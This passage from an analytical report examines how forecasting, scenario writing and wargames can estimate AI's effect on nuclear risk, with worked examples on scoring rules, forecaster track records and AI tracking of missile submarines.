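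On the logarithmic score, understating the danger tenfold adds 0.014 to a forecaster's average penalty, a quarter of what a perfect forecaster would get. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this rule for catastrophes because it gives a much larger penalty to people who assigned a tiny probability to something that then happened. It reduces the bias towards low forecasts but doesn't remove it, since overstating the danger tenfold still adds about five times as much as understating it.

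### How many questions a test would need

These averages only become visible over many questions. If each event has a 1 percent chance, the probability that none of $n$ independent events happens is $0.99^n$, which falls to about 5 percent at $n = 300$. A researcher therefore needs about 300 independent questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one event.

One event would not settle which forecast is right either, though it would slightly favour 0.1 percent over 1 percent. The chance of exactly one event in 300 cases is 22 percent if the true probability is 0.1 percent, and 15 percent if it is 1 percent.

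Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe can't be checked against outcomes in any useful time, because the estimated probabilities are so low. The experts' median in the 2024 survey was equivalent to about 0.25 percent a year, and at that rate it would take about 1,200 years to reach a 95 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. At the superforecasters' 0.05 percent, it would take about 6,000 years. Asking about many pairs of countries wouldn't help much, because one crisis could change the answer for several pairs at once.

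Nobody can test whether forecasters' very low probabilities of nuclear war are well calibrated. Forecasters could practise on thousands of other unlikely events, such as a coup in a particular country next month. This would show whether the events they give a 0.1 percent chance happen about once in 1,000 times, but someone would still have to argue that the skill carries over to nuclear war.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

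The best evidence on long-range forecasts about nuclear weapons is the study by Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 they asked 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they asked 34 people, 11 of them specialists, the same question about a similar list. They also asked the 1997 group 40 questions about secession and changes to borders. Participants spent only about a minute on each country.

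By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts. India and Pakistan had tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Across both lists, the answer after 25 years was yes for 12 percent of the nuclear questions and 23 percent of the border questions.

The proliferation specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When they gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. Over 10 and 25 years they also easily beat a rule that always predicts no change, and another that gives every country the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092.

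Specialists' advantage in forecasting proliferation may come from knowledge that stays useful for decades, such as which governments have weapons programmes. Specialists in nuclear command also know things that outsiders don't. But much of what they would need to know about AI in nuclear command is secret, and they have had few chances to make forecasts about it and learn from their mistakes.

The study also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance of predicting well, and the samples were small. Participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and had to round anything below 5 percent down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero, and someone who put the probability at 4 percent gave the same answer as someone who put it at 0.001 percent.

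The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. On average, proliferation specialists gave it 5 percent within ten years and 11 percent within 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 percent. No war happened, so the specialists got the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists did worse than the others, with 0.85 against 0.73. The specialists' better real score is therefore very weak evidence that they understood the risk better, since anyone who gave a lower probability would also have scored better.

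### The 2022 tournament so far

More recent evidence comes from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. These questions cover subjects including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, energy and AI.

Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that kept moving as before. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak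 evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, though not the trend algorithm.

In this tournament, participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks. A government therefore can't use track records to choose between the experts' 5 percent estimate for nuclear catastrophe and the superforecasters' 1 percent.

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates may also reflect who joined and stayed, as well as what they knew. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about global catastrophes.

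### Forecasts of AI progress

Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
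| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four failures aren't separate, because the same advances in large language models lie behind them all. The forecasters underestimated those advances but were too optimistic about hydrogen from renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. So nobody can apply a general correction for technology forecasts to AI in nuclear forces.

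Still, a forecaster who underestimates AI will probably underestimate its effect on nuclear risk. Suppose that only one new capability matters, such as AI that can reliably find missile submarines. Let $c$ be the chance that it arrives within the period, and $r$ the relative risk of nuclear catastrophe if it does. If its arrival is unrelated to how dangerous the world already is, the overall relative risk is

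$$RR = 1 + c(r-1)$$

If the capability would double the risk, a forecaster who gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving gets an overall relative risk of 1.1, and one who gives it a 25 percent chance gets 1.25. If it does arrive, the relative risk is 2. On average, the two groups gave chances close to these to the AI results that came true.

The same error also hides benefits. Suppose instead that the new capability is a false-alarm filter that would halve the risk. The two forecasters would estimate relative risks of about 0.95 and 0.88, although the relative risk with a working filter is 0.5. Doubt about AI progress pulls the estimate towards 1 whether AI is harmful or helpful. A panel may therefore conclude that AI will hardly change nuclear risk just because its members don't expect AI to become very capable.

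High scores on mathematics tests don't show that AI can find submarines, though, and armed forces may take years to adopt a system that works. A forecaster who underestimates progress and overestimates adoption could be roughly right by accident. Asking for $c$ and $r$ separately, as a survey with slow and rapid AI scenarios would, is safer. If AI advances faster than expected, an analyst can change $c$ without asking the nuclear experts again.

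### Small probabilities are unstable

Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters with good records estimated the risk of dying in London from a nuclear explosion within a month. Five of them belonged to Samotsvety, a group that had won two seasons of a forecasting tournament. As Samotsvety (2022) explains, their readers were deciding whether to leave the city, so the forecasters allowed for the chance of getting out in time. Their combined figures were:

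| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war between Russia and NATO within a month | 0.067% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London, given such a war | 18% |
| A well-informed person fails to leave beforehand | 25% |
| Someone still in London dies | 78% |
| All four | 0.0024%, or 24 in a million |

The individual answers ran from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, so the highest was more than a million times the lowest. Without the extremes, the range was only 7 to 61, so most of the spread came from very few answers. Samotsvety left the extremes out of its headline figure of 24. Including them would have lowered it to 3.1.

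A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast gave an estimate about ten times higher. Samotsvety attributed a factor of three to the expert's doubts that people would leave London in time, and most of the rest to how the expert had averaged earlier estimates of nuclear risk. If so, much of the gap came from assumptions about evacuation and the method of averaging, rather than from different views about war.

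One of the forecasters gave the combined estimate about a 25 percent chance of being at least ten times too low, including a 5 percent chance of being a hundred times too low. In the Samotsvety discussion, a colleague worked out what this would mean for the average:

$$0.75\times 1 + 0.20\times 10 + 0.05\times 100 = 7.75$$

The risk to use in a decision would then be almost eight times the published estimate, and nearly two thirds of it would come from the 5 percent chance of a very large error. The forecaster then reconsidered, lowered the two chances to about 10 and 0.5 percent, and concluded that the published estimate should roughly double. Reconsidering how wrong the group might be had cut the adjusted risk to about a quarter of its earlier value, although nothing had happened in Ukraine to justify the change.

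Forecasts of the earlier steps were more stable. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that 13 of the site's best forecasters gave a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia a 0.35 percent chance in 2022. Samotsvety's estimate of 0.067 percent a month for any nuclear war between Russia and NATO comes to about 0.8 percent a year. The two figures are compatible, since most such wars would presumably involve fewer than the 200 warheads that Metaculus required for a full-scale exchange.

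By October, Russian nuclear threats had made the danger look much more immediate, and Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. It did not, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.026. A forecast of 1 percent would have had a better score, 0.0001. But even if 16 percent was right, there was an 84 percent chance that Russia would not use one, so the outcome is weak evidence that the forecast was too high.

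The answer format can also affect the small probabilities people give. On all but one of its questions, Metaculus accepted nothing below 1 percent, so its median of 1 percent for a nuclear explosion in Ukraine means 1 percent or less. The effect was far larger in a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

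The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which caused the drop. Researchers could find out by giving some people odds without rare examples and others percentages with rare examples. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity below its announcement, thought the format had probably affected experts and superforecasters less. That is plausible, because they are more used to probabilities, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their answers several hundredfold.

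If a question format shrinks every probability by the same factor, the relative risk stays the same. This is a reason to ask experts directly how much AI multiplies the risk. That question may introduce other biases, because experts who are unsure can easily answer 1, meaning no effect, and a vivid story about AI could push their answers up.

### What the remedies can establish

One response is to give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method. Each expert states a range for perhaps 20 quantities that the researchers know and the experts don't. The range has a lower limit that the expert thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value, and an upper limit with a 5 percent chance of being too low. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values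 should land in the four intervals. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ are the expected shares, $s_i$ are the actual shares, and $\chi^2_3$ is a standard statistical distribution used to measure the gap between them. If the true answers to 20 questions fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across an expert's four intervals, the expert scores 1. An overconfident expert whose answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to anyone below a chosen cut-off. The overconfident expert would have almost no influence on the result.

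For AI and nuclear command, the test questions could cover how many false alarms occurred in a year whose records are now public, or how often an image-recognition system missed a missile launcher in a trial. Good answers would be a reason to trust an expert's inputs to a false-alarm model, but they would not validate a forecast of 0.1 percent, because 20 questions can barely test whether the expert's 5 percent limits are right.

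Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasts on questions that may never have an answer. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another skilled panel working on the same question, and the closest predictions win. If forecasters expect the other panel to reason well, their best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer. Researchers can pay the winners within weeks. When estimating AI's effect, they can use the method for both of the cases being compared, including the one that never happens because governments choose a different policy.

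Reciprocal scoring, however, measures agreement. If both panels underestimate AI's effect, a forecaster who correctly expects a larger one will lose money. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in the 2022 tournament who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement, but they may also have held fairly typical views, which would have made other people's answers easier to guess.

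Short-term indicators are events that could happen within a few years and that forecasters think would change their long-term estimates, so they can provide evidence much sooner than waiting for a war would. Suppose people who think AI greatly raises nuclear risk give a 60 percent chance that a nuclear-armed state will publicly trace a serious false alarm to AI by 2030, while people who think it doesn't give 20 percent. Such an announcement would triple the odds that the first group is right rather than the second, and its absence by 2030 would halve them.

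Short-term forecasts can help settle a dispute about long-term risk only if the two sides make different predictions. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 short-term indicators, although they disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate their questions together and commit beforehand to how far each answer would change their minds. Questions about nuclear command would also have to concern events that outsiders can observe. A state that traced a false alarm to its own software might well keep it secret, and the worried side's correct forecast would then be scored as wrong.

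## Writing scenarios of AI in a nuclear crisis

Forecasters can only give a probability to an event that somebody has thought of. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Scenario writers describe a possible course of events without having to say how probable it is. They do this to find possibilities that forecasters have left out, and to check whether a plan would still work if one of them came true.

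### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios of nuclear war because there was so little history to reason from. *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (Scoblic, 2023) explains that Kahn's colleagues turned to game theory and systems analysis, while he invented cases and called the result "ersatz experience". In the late 1950s he imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer programmed to recognise an unacceptable provocation and retaliate. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) explains that he meant it as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. Yet the Soviet Union reportedly considered such a fully automatic system before it settled on the semi-automated Perimetr.

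Pierre Wack, an executive at Royal Dutch Shell, came across scenarios at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded. Shell's managers assumed they would keep their access to Middle Eastern oil, and Wack used scenarios to make them question this. Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, and Shell's experience made the method famous. That experience is weak evidence that scenarios work, though, because companies whose scenarios missed the crisis had little reason to publicise them.

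Scoblic had 20 nuclear specialists spend a day writing scenarios of the nuclear dangers the United States might face in 2043. Afterwards, they gave the exercise a median rating of 4 out of 5 for usefulness, but few said they had changed their opinions about the future. One who reported little change said the group had considered ideas they had never had before. The exercise may have widened the range of possibilities the specialists considered without much changing their views of which were likely, but a satisfaction survey with no comparison group can't establish that.

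### Crossing two uncertainties

The best-known procedure starts with a list of everything that might shape the future in question. The group rates each item by how uncertain it is and how much it matters, merges items that overlap, and chooses two that are both highly uncertain and important. Assigning two possible values to each of these items gives four combinations, each describing a possible world. A team then works out how each world would operate and how it could have come about.

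In *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026) used scenarios to assess a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States plans to put on attack submarines in the 2030s. They first interviewed 18 experts and traced their disagreement about the missile more to different expectations of how crises unfold than to different facts. They then built scenarios from combinations of two variables, the pace of progress in sensing, tracking and strike technology and whether other countries see US nuclear forces as defensive or offensive. Participants thought the missile would make little difference if progress was steady and US forces were seen as defensive. With the same technology but US forces seen as offensive, they judged the missile stabilising under some conditions.

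Perception matters at least as much for AI that tracks missile submarines. Suppose one country, the hunter, uses AI to combine data from sonar, satellites and underwater drones, and another, the defender, relies on its missile submarines to retaliate. The two uncertainties are whether the tracking works and whether the defender believes it works.

A scenario in which tracking "works" needs to define the word. A submarine moving quietly at speed $v$ could be anywhere in an area of $\pi(vt)^2$ at a time $t$ after its last detection. At 10 kilometres an hour, that is about 79 square kilometres after half an hour and 11,300 after six hours, so an old detection is of little use. Mobile missile launchers on land pose the same problem. Geist and Lohn report that even with good tracking, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads with a flight time of ten minutes to be confident of destroying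 one launcher.

The hunter also has to find every submarine. If it can locate each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it can locate four at once only 66 percent of the time. Britain normally has just one missile submarine on patrol, so the same system would threaten Britain much more than the United States. In this example, tracking works if the hunter can locate all the submarines at sea precisely enough to destroy them before they can fire.

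| World | Who has a reason to strike first | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking works and the defender believes it | Both | The defender keeps submarines near home under escort, builds more land-based missiles and raises its alert level |
| Tracking works but the defender doubts it | The hunter | The defender's patrols stay normal while the hunter buys sensors and moves fast weapons closer |
| Tracking fails but the defender believes it works | The defender | The defender behaves as in the first world, while the hunter's secret trials keep losing submarines |
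| Tracking fails and the defender doubts it works | Neither | Patrols stay normal and the hunter's programme stays small |

A defender that fears losing its submarines behaves the same way whether or not the fear is justified, so an outsider can't tell from its patrols and alerts whether the oceans have become transparent. If the state hunting the submarines knows that its tracking doesn't work, it may not understand why the defender has raised its alert level and may suspect that the defender is preparing to attack.

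If tracking works but the defender doubts that it does, the situation would look calm, but the calm could end in a day if the hunter revealed its ability during a crisis to force a concession. If tracking doesn't work but the defender fears that it does, the hunter can't easily reassure it. The hunter would deny being able to track the weapons whether or not that was true, so the defender has no reason to believe the denial. Geist and Lohn suggest a more practical form of reassurance for land-based launchers. Countries could agree to keep the weapons needed for a disarming strike a certain distance away, because inspectors can check where weapons are more easily than what software can do.

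### Adding more factors

The four worlds leave out whether the hunter judges its own tracking system correctly. A hunter that wrongly trusted its tracking could attack and then face retaliation from a submarine it had missed. Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more factors. The analyst lists the possible values of each factor, writes out every combination and removes the inconsistent ones.

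| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tracking finds | No submarines, some, or all |
| What the hunter thinks | It finds all of them, or it may not |
| What the defender thinks | It finds all of them, or it may not |
| How the defender responds | No change, better hiding, or higher alert |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3, or 36 combinations. A defender that doubts the tracking would have no reason to raise its alert level because of it, which rules out six. A hunter that had found every submarine for years would probably know that it had, which rules out another six. One combination is ruled out both times, so 25 remain.

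One of the 25 worlds looks especially dangerous. In it, the tracking finds only some of the defender's submarines, but both sides think it finds all of them, and the defender is on high alert. The hunter wrongly thinks it could win a nuclear war by striking first, and the defender wrongly thinks it is about to lose its means of retaliation. The original four worlds would not have led anyone to consider this case.

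However, analysts must use judgement to decide which combinations are inconsistent. A navy might distrust software that had found every submarine, perhaps because nobody could explain how it worked. An analyst who too quickly ruled out the combination of accurate software and a distrustful navy would overlook a plausible scenario, the kind of mistake the method is meant to reduce.

### Working backwards from an outcome

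Scenario writers can also start with an outcome and ask what would have to happen to produce it. Suppose the defender launches nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes the hunter has started sinking its submarines. Its leaders would have to see something that looked like an attack, which could be an accident. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, and the French navy at first thought its vessel had hit a container. If two rivals' submarines collided during a crisis, either navy might first suspect an attack.

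The defender would probably mistake an accident for an attack only if its advisers already believed that the hunter could follow its submarines. That belief might have started years earlier, when a company or navy exaggerated the results of a trial. Working backwards leads to two modest precautions, avoiding boasts about tracking and setting up a way to explain naval accidents quickly.

The procedure works well for finding such precautions but is little help in estimating risk, because a determined writer can nearly always find some path to an outcome, even an unlikely one.

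### RAND's workshops on 2040

The submarine question divided the experts whom RAND brought together in May and June 2017 to consider how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn describe three workshops. The 16 people at the first, in Santa Monica, included many RAND researchers. They began with world politics because the organisers thought it was easier to predict than AI, and they considered four scenarios:

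- New START collapses and Russia gains a significant advantage over the United States in strategic nuclear weapons by the early 2030s.
- China gradually catches up with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons and persuades an invading Indian force to withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean regime attacks South Korea, Japan and China, devastating the region.

Participants added details of each side's weapons and sensors, then looked for uses of AI that would interest the governments involved. Since then, New START has expired and China's arsenal has grown, but Russia has not gained the advantage described in the first scenario and China is still far from parity.

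The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven worked on AI, five on national security, three on both and four on neither. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its adversary's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed. Its members included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that can fool another, and they thought a state could always use similar methods to deceive the system looking for its launchers.

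At the third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, 15 people, including officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, considered how they would respond. They suggested attacking the sensors and communications network instead of the AI. This might work, but in a crisis it could also look like the start of a war.

Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' views into three camps. "Complacents" thought that tasks such as finding hidden launchers would remain too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance even if rivals only believed it worked. "Subversionists" focused on how an enemy could deceive or hack the AI, which might calm a defender or encourage an attacker. In the submarine example, the camps would disagree mainly about which worlds are likely, and might still agree about what would happen in each.

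Overall, participants agreed that AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability by 2040, but they did not agree on how or why. They thought the riskiest time would be just after a new capability arrived, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. They also saw possible benefits, such as more reliable early warning. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most AI engineers, so their agreement may partly reflect who attended.

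The workshops produced no probabilities. Geist and Lohn also set aside two extreme futures for AI, one in which progress stalls and one in which machines far surpass human intelligence, because neither would leave much for a nuclear analyst to study. Forecasters have greatly underestimated AI progress since then, so ignoring the second looks riskier now than it did in 2018.

### The 2025 exercise on AI in nuclear command

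The most fully developed recent scenarios of AI in a nuclear crisis are in *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute wrote them for a workshop of more than 60 people in Washington on 10 April 2025. According to its *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), participants included a former head of US Strategic Command, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scenarios combine different levels of AI use in nuclear command with international rules of different strengths.

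| World | AI in nuclear command | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, but it may not recommend or alter target lists | A declaration signed by every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea |
| AI Arms Race | Widespread, including targeting | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Limited to support work such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting, with weak verification |
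| Asymmetric Instability | The United States and China are cautious, but Russia, Pakistan and North Korea are not | None that anyone can enforce |

Each group had to summarise its world in a sentence and name the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 to produce it. Each group then considered how AI would affect early warning, targeting and advice to leaders. Participants were asked not to "fight the scenario", meaning that they should accept its premises even if they found them unlikely.

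AI adoption in the fourth world is uneven rather than low, so the grid has no world with little AI and weak rules. That combination may be the closest to the world of 2026, in which public evidence suggests slow adoption and the UN's resolution is not binding.

The written descriptions also include many of the conclusions that participants might otherwise have reached themselves. In the arms race description, AI already shortens decision times and makes pre-emptive strikes more likely. A group that then lists these as the main risks is repeating the premise, so its answer adds no evidence.

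The worlds differ in how governments respond to near misses involving AI. In both stable worlds, near misses frighten governments into restraint. In Asymmetric Instability, AI also causes false alarms, but Russia, Pakistan and North Korea carry on. Historians could study whether an AI near miss would lead to restraint, and forecasters could predict it. The answer matters because it affects whether a small accident in the next few years would raise or lower the later risk.

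The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) lists the main lessons from the day: stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions, and no existing framework credibly covers certifying AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command. The institute also wants wargames designed for the subject, in which people would play through such a crisis under pressure. These are sensible research priorities, but they don't indicate which of the four worlds is most likely.

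### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability but not raise it. The AI Stability Zone includes near misses in Ukraine and Taiwan, a declaration started by the United States and China, signatures from nearly all the other nuclear-armed states, and a speech in which Kim Jong Un makes similar promises. If each of these four events had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24 percent. Yet the speech may make the story more believable to a reader.

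The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In 1982, they had asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul to estimate probabilities for the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations.

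The second question describes one particular way for relations to break down, so its probability can't be higher:

$$P(\text{invasion and suspension}) \le P(\text{suspension})$$

But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

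Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. That makes the result more relevant to scenarios, whose readers usually see a detailed story without the plain version beside it. An expert who reads a gripping scenario in which AI starts a nuclear war may give that scenario a higher probability than they would have given to AI starting one in any way.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a related problem in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked people to judge how likely various futures for Canada and Japan were, and had them work through scenarios of how each might come about. The futures covered all the possibilities and did not overlap, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. After the scenario exercises, people's estimates added up to more than that, because they raised many of them without lowering the others enough.

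Dividing every estimate by the total would make them add up to 100 percent but wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. Suppose someone gives three scenarios probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 120. Rescaling makes them 42, 33 and 25 percent. If the first figure was too high only because its scenario was longer and more vivid, it would still be too high relative to the others.

Defenders reply that this criticism judges scenarios as forecasts, which they were never meant to be. Scoblic writes that his scenarios were not supposed to be exhaustive, mutually exclusive or predictive. In one of them, written before October 2023, a water crisis that begins in Gaza in 2038 pushes Iran and Israel towards nuclear war. The real war in Gaza began before the scenario was published. The scenario was wrong about the timing and the cause, but using it to prepare for a conflict in Gaza that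 drew in Iran would still have been worthwhile.

Defenders of scenarios can also cite Tetlock's earlier research, in which events that experts considered certain happened only 80 percent of the time. They can argue that experts are too attached to one expected future and that scenarios loosen that attachment. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia claim more modestly that scenarios reveal people's assumptions without removing them.

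This is a good defence of using scenarios to find possibilities and test plans. It is less convincing when the same experts are later asked for probabilities, because the exercise may have raised their estimates whatever its purpose. Tetlock's experiments also suggest that scenarios most affect flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, and have less effect on those most committed to a single theory.

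### Using scenarios as conditions for forecasts

A practical remedy is to estimate the scenario's probability separately from its consequences. One group of forecasters, preferably people who did not write the scenario, estimates how likely it is. Another group assumes it has happened and estimates the chance of nuclear catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment did the second part in its escalation workshops, using invented crises that included assumptions about each country's military policies and capabilities. The Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* uses a much simpler condition, the deployment of US nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific.

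A condition should contain only the details that matter. More detail makes the consequences easier to judge, but it also makes the condition less likely to come true, and if it doesn't come true, the forecast can't be tested or used. For example, "Tracking works and the defender believes it" is a better condition than several pages describing how that happened.

Forecasters must also be able to tell whether the condition has been met. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a project with Metaculus, includes a question on whether the United States or China will have integrated an artificial neural network into nuclear command before 2028, according to public information available in 2038. The ten-year wait allows time for secret information to become public. But a network that predicted when a radio needed repair might meet the condition, just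 as one that advised the president would, so a "yes" would be little help in judging the danger.

The submarine example can now be turned into an estimate, using invented figures. Suppose tracking has a 10 percent chance of working by 2040, and the chance that the defender believes it works is 60 percent if it does and 20 percent if it doesn't. The last column is the risk of nuclear catastrophe relative to the world in which tracking fails and the defender knows it.

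| World | Probability | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Works, believed | 6% | 3 |
| Works, doubted | 4% | 1.5 |
| Fails, believed | 18% | 2.5 |
| Fails, doubted | 72% | 1 |

The probabilities add up to 100 percent by construction, which prevents the error in Tetlock's experiments. The overall relative risk is

$$0.06\times 3 + 0.04\times 1.5 + 0.18\times 2.5 + 0.72\times 1 = 1.41$$

On these figures, about two thirds of the added risk comes from false beliefs that tracking works, because they are three times as likely as justified ones. If better information cut the chance of a false belief from 20 to 5 percent, the relative risk would fall to about 1.21 without any change in the technology. The relative risks may be too high, since the median forecast of catastrophe in the 2024 survey did not change when participants supposed that missile submarines had become less reliable.

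The signs in the earlier table can be used to update the probabilities. Suppose the defender starts keeping its submarines close to home, and that it is four times as likely to do this if it believes the tracking works than if it doesn't. The chance that it believes this then rises from 24 to about 56 percent, but the chance that such a belief is correct stays at one in four. A government that can't find out which world it is in can still look for policies that would help in several of them, such as keeping fast weapons away from the other side's patrol areas.

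## Wargames with human players

In a wargame, people play the leaders and make the decisions that the writer would make in a scenario, so the outcome can surprise even the game's designer. American analysts and officials have played through nuclear crises this way since the 1950s.

### How a game runs

The organisers first assign roles. In a nuclear crisis game, a team often plays a national cabinet, with a head of state, ministers and an intelligence adviser. A briefing explains the crisis and each side's forces. In each move, the team discusses the situation and writes down its orders. Referees then decide what the orders achieved and tell each team what it would know about the results, a step called adjudication. The next move starts from the resulting situation.

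After the last move, the players explain their decisions in a debrief. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls this step essential because much of a game's value lies in how and why players reached their decisions, especially if they play it only once or twice.

Adjudication can shape the result. If the referees believe that any nuclear strike leads to all-out war, a strike in the game will lead to all-out war. Designers can use fixed rules or a scripted opponent instead, but these also reflect somebody's beliefs. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, contrasts the mathematicians' games, which quickly escalated to nuclear use, with the social scientists' more realistic games, in which players showed restraint.

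A seminar game is a single exercise, often with senior players and a detailed scenario. In 1983, a US game called Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange that ruined the simulated world. Rautenbach (2025) writes in *Play to prevent* that the game helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. One game can show that a plan might fail in this way, but not how often it would. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 exercise on AI in nuclear command was also a single event, so it has the same limit.

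An experimental game is simpler, so that many groups can play it. The organisers vary one feature, such as access to an AI adviser, and choose at random which teams get it. If enough teams play, a clear difference between the two sets of teams is probably due to that feature.

### Officials in Cold War games

The richest evidence on how senior officials behave in such games comes from the Cold War. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972. Players generally decided against nuclear attacks. They cited fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about the military need for nuclear weapons in nine, and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They raised ethical arguments in only three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

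Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, found about a quarter of these classifications debatable. In a 1972 game, for example, players said nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited fighting they faced and that nobody could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly counted both points only as fear of retaliation, although the first is about military usefulness.

Ludvik also complains that Pauly says too little about the scenarios. Pauly's online appendix describes one only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO did not intervene, the players' restraint would need no theory to explain it. Pauly's counts are therefore better evidence of what officials discussed than of why they held back.

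### Cyber weapons against nuclear command

Pauly's games differed from one another in many ways. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave 580 players in 115 teams the same two crises and changed only what each team knew about cyber weapons.

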